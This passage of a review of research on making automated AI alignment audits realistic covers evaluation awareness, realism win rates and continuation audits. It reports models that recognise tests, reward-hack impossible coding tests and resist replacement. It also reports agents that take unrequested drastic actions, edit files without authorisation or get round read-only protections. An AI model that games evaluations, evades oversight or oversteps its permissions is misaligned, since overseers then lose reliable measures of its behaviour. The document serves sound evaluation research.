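Anthropic responded mostly by giving the auditor more context. Its researchers found that detailed seeds produced more realistic audits, because the models were not very good at inventing a scenario from scratch. When they revised the seeds for *Petri 2.0* (2026), they found that the auditor had filled gaps in vague seeds with unrealistic details, so they added specific names, places and background. Most of the additions described the scene, and the auditor already knew the purpose of the test.

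### Evaluation awareness

An audit can be misleading if the target model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The target may then behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

Souly and colleagues divide the cues that can make a target suspect a test into those from the task and those from the surroundings. A request to change the values of the model that will replace the target is a task cue. A user who doesn't behave like a person, or a tool result that contradicts an earlier one, is a cue from the surroundings. Better simulation can remove cues from the surroundings without changing what the audit measures. Task cues are harder to remove because the task is often what the audit is meant to examine. Souly and colleagues argue that task cues need not invalidate the audit, because the target would be just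 as likely to suspect a test if it met the same task in real use. That argument holds only if such tasks occur in real use, and many of the most worrying ones don't yet.

The simplest way to measure awareness is to count how often the target mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this gives only a lower bound. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the British institute's figures for two successive Claude models. When testers asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so counting only those would have made the newer model seem less aware.

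Donnelly and colleagues also tried to detect evaluation awareness from a model's internal activity. They trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tested whether three families of methods for reading internal activity could predict when the symbol would appear. None did so reliably, even though the trained model relied on conspicuous cues, such as questions that look like exam questions.

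Another approach is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Ratings also depended on which model wrote the replies in the real transcripts, which accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation. Every model rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. A developer who compares models on a mixed pool of transcripts may therefore rank them wrongly.

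It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues review experiments in which researchers directly strengthened or weakened this awareness. Safety-related behaviour shifted, but in different directions for different models. In another study, adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models.

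### Realism win rates

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use a measure that doesn't depend on what the target chooses to mention. They pair an audit transcript with a real one and ask a judging model which is more realistic. They repeat this with many real transcripts and calculate

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the audit / all pairs

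An audit that the judge picks in 8 of 25 pairs scores 32 per cent. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, the score would be about 50 per cent.

The team tried this on audits for reward hacking, in which a coding agent makes its work appear to pass a check without doing what the check is for. Each of the five scenarios contained a test that no honest fix could pass, and the user asked the target not to change the tests. With ordinary Petri, the average win rate over 50 audits was 4.6 per cent. It rose to 32.8 per cent when the auditor could also use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Without these materials, the judge's explanations often described the audit as "too clean". With them, this reason was much less common, and unrealistic users and artificial pressure also came up less. Inconsistent tool results came up slightly more, probably because a real codebase gives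 the auditor more to keep track of.

Real materials helped much less when the task revealed that it was a test. In another scenario, the target learned that a newer model was about to replace it and had a chance to prevent its own shutdown. Even with the materials, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the seed to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0 per cent without the materials and 19.3 per cent with them. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests, which supports Souly and colleagues' point about task cues.

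Making only the user messages more realistic also helped little. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of real users' prompts for five sycophancy scenarios, which test whether a model tells users what they want to hear. The auditor's opening messages did not become much harder to spot. A companion project made the opening messages more convincing, but the complete conversations were no harder to spot, because realistic wording doesn't hide an unusual subject or a story that unfolds too neatly.

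*Petri 2.0* uses a second model to check each of the auditor's actions and ask for a rewrite of any that seem implausible. Together with the revised seeds, this reduced stated awareness of being tested in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. The revised seeds alone reduced it by 21.7 per cent and the checking model alone by 37.2 per cent. Some targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests this was because the opportunities for misconduct had become less conspicuous and the targets sometimes missed them. In the current version of Petri, the check is off by default.

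### Changing what the auditor reads

A more realistic audit may find a different amount of misconduct. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how Petri's scores change when the auditor has more to read. They used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each auditor tested each target for harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy, with 20 runs per combination. Three judging models scored every transcript from 1 to 10.

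In every condition the auditor's seed described the behaviour under study and the setting. In one condition the auditor had only this seed, and in another it also had a real open-source codebase to use for inspiration. In a third it had transcripts of the target's performance on a published benchmark for a similar behaviour, with the abstract of the benchmark's paper to explain them. The table gives the average reward-hacking scores.

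| Auditor and target | Seed only | With a codebase | With transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The codebase lowered the score in both pairs where it was high enough to fall. The transcripts raised it in all four, but most of that rise probably came from the abstract. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor the abstract without any transcripts, the score rose by most of the same amount. The abstract describes a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. This shows the auditor how to build a situation in which reward hacking can happen, but gives it no information about the particular target.

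The score therefore describes the target in the situations that a particular auditor builds. Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 or 6.1 with the same auditor, depending on what the auditor had read, and neither figure is its general rate of reward hacking. Scores also vary between auditors. With the seed alone, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol ran the audit and 3.9 when Grok 4.5 did. A developer who compares two models needs to keep the auditor and its context fixed, and even then the comparison may hold only for the kind of situation that auditor builds.

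Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. The harmful-compliance results cover only the two pairs with Grok as auditor, because GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked its requests in two of the three conditions.

Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the codebase's effect on reward hacking. The auditor may have committed to a scenario that suited the audit badly, or the target may cheat less when its surroundings look real. Realism ratings rose with the codebase in the same two pairs in which the score fell, which fits the second explanation. But those were the only pairs in which the score could fall much, so the match is weak evidence.

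Kissane and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in reward hacking when real materials made their audits more realistic. Slater and colleagues reran the five Kissane scenarios with their own four pairs. The real materials lowered scores in three of the pairs on the 1-to-10 scale, but the drop was no longer significant under the original yes-or-no grading. Yes-or-no grading may be too coarse to detect a real effect, and the two teams also tested different targets. The rise from transcripts did not reappear in these scenarios under the 1-to-10 scoring. One likely reason is that the Kissane seeds already contained an instruction for the auditor to include an impossible test, so the abstract added little.

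The auditor had information about the misconduct in every condition. The experiment therefore shows how more information affects an auditor already informed of the test's purpose, but not how an auditor with less information would behave.

### Refining each message

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make audits more realistic. The first spends more computing on each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. A second copy of the target model criticises each draft for realism and the auditor rewrites it, and this happens twice. The copy also compares the versions in pairs and picks the one most like real use. The second technique runs the target inside software that developers use for coding agents, such as Claude Code, so the auditor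 doesn't have to invent the target's system prompt and tools.

| Target | Refined messages, 149 seeds | Real agent software, coding seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

The figures are realism win rates, judged by the target model. Both techniques helped every target, but newer and stronger models still identified most of the audits. Unusual tasks don't fully explain the remaining gap. Ahlqvist and colleagues started some audits with the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Neither technique alone raised the win rate to 20 per cent for the two Claude models. Souly and colleagues had earlier found that their best model could pick out audits of ordinary coding tasks only 62 per cent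 of the time, close to guessing. Their models were older and they compared transcripts differently, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to better detection.

Refinement also made audits drift from their seeds. With GPT-5.5 as target, a score for how well the audit kept to its purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drift came from the critic, GPT-5.5, which took the seed's goal into account in about 9 per cent of its criticisms, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 replaced it as critic, the audits kept to their purpose again.

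The refined, more realistic audits found different misconduct. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three targets and fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the refined audits seldom created the extreme circumstances that triggered it. Longer audits with more attempts, which used a similar amount of computing, found more misconduct but were less realistic. A researcher who wants to find any misconduct at all may prefer the longer audits, but there is more reason to refine if the concern is that the target is behaving well because it has recognised the test.

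### Audits that continue real sessions

An auditor that struggles to invent a convincing scene can start from a real one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a model choose a natural point to cut each of 100 public coding sessions. The auditor read a seed and the session up to the cut, then continued as the same user for up to three exchanges. It steered the session towards a situation that the researchers chose, whereas the simulator in ordinary replay pursues what the real user wanted.

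The study looked for agents that do more than the user authorised. In one scenario, the user asks only "how" and "why" questions, and the judge checks whether the target changes any files. Kimi K3 did so in 31 of 100 sessions and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15. In another, the file the target needs to edit is read-only. Each of the three targets got round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they took it for a fault. After the researchers added a written rule against editing protected files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still got round the protection in 13 sessions.

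The realism win rate was 42 per cent for a sample of 90 continued sessions and 43 per cent for the real sessions they came from. Audits that the auditor built from scratch for the same scenarios scored 29 per cent. In the 900 continued audits, no target stated that it was being tested, and five expressed uncertainty about whether they were. One of the 100 real sessions contained a similar remark.

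The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of each transcript was real and the judge could have been responding mainly to the part that the auditor didn't write. Lim and Neo found that 92 per cent of the variation in win rates came from differences between sessions, which is consistent with this explanation. A small model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was both auditor and judge, and a stronger judge might have noticed where the auditor took over. None of the targets had written the earlier replies, and the study did not check whether they recognised that the history wasn't their own.

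Lim and Neo instructed the auditor to observe the target more than push it. As a result, the auditor sometimes never gave the target an opportunity to misbehave. In a scenario about using a colleague's login details, some targets never ran a command that would have revealed the details. A clean result in such a run does not show how the target would have behaved if it had seen them.

### Whether one model should plan and speak

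In Petri, as Anthropic describes it, a single auditor both makes the plan and interacts with the target. A team could instead split the work between a planner and a speaker. The planner would read the seed, set the scene and decide what happens next. The speaker would write the user's messages from what that person knows and wants, without ever seeing the seed. In the audit for lying, the planner could make a refund costly for the shop, while the speaker would be told only that Dana's kettle leaks and that she wants her money back. To make Dana change direction, the planner would have to give her a reason that she could have in her own life.

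The best argument for a single auditor, rather than a separate planner and speaker, is that targets do unexpected things. When the target opens a file nobody planned for, the auditor must invent its contents and keep the user's messages consistent with them. A planner and a speaker with different information could contradict each other. A speaker that isn't told the audit's purpose may also drift from it, as the refined audits did when the critic stopped taking the goal into account.

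Dividing the work would reduce leading questions, because a speaker can't hint at misconduct it has never read about. It might still guess, though. In the search-query experiment, models used knowledge that their characters lacked, and a model given a suspiciously dramatic brief may well work out what the test is for. But the planner couldn't directly make the user ask the question about the authorities.

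Dividing the work would probably make conversations only modestly more realistic, since better user messages did little for whole conversations. The stronger reason to do it is that misconduct becomes easier to attribute. If the user never hinted at the misconduct, the target is more likely to have started it. This matters most when an audit score goes into a published comparison of models, because readers can't see the hints. In exploratory work, where researchers read the interesting transcripts anyway, a single auditor is simpler and a bad question is easy to spot.

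None of these studies compared a divided auditor with a single one. The closest working example is *RealCLI*, in which the simulated user works from a script written before the test. The software keeps a permanent log of every message and every item released, and an independent judge checks the simulated user's conduct separately from the agent's. A script suits a coding benchmark, where the designers know in advance what they want to ask. But audits are meant partly to find behavior that their designers didn't foresee, and a script can't follow up on it.

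Some audits have no simulated user to withhold information from. In half of the settings that Souly and colleagues designed, the target receives a task and works alone, and the auditor only writes tool results and sends a fixed notice if the target stops. Any hint can then come only through the invented files and results, which a separate simulated user would not have written anyway.
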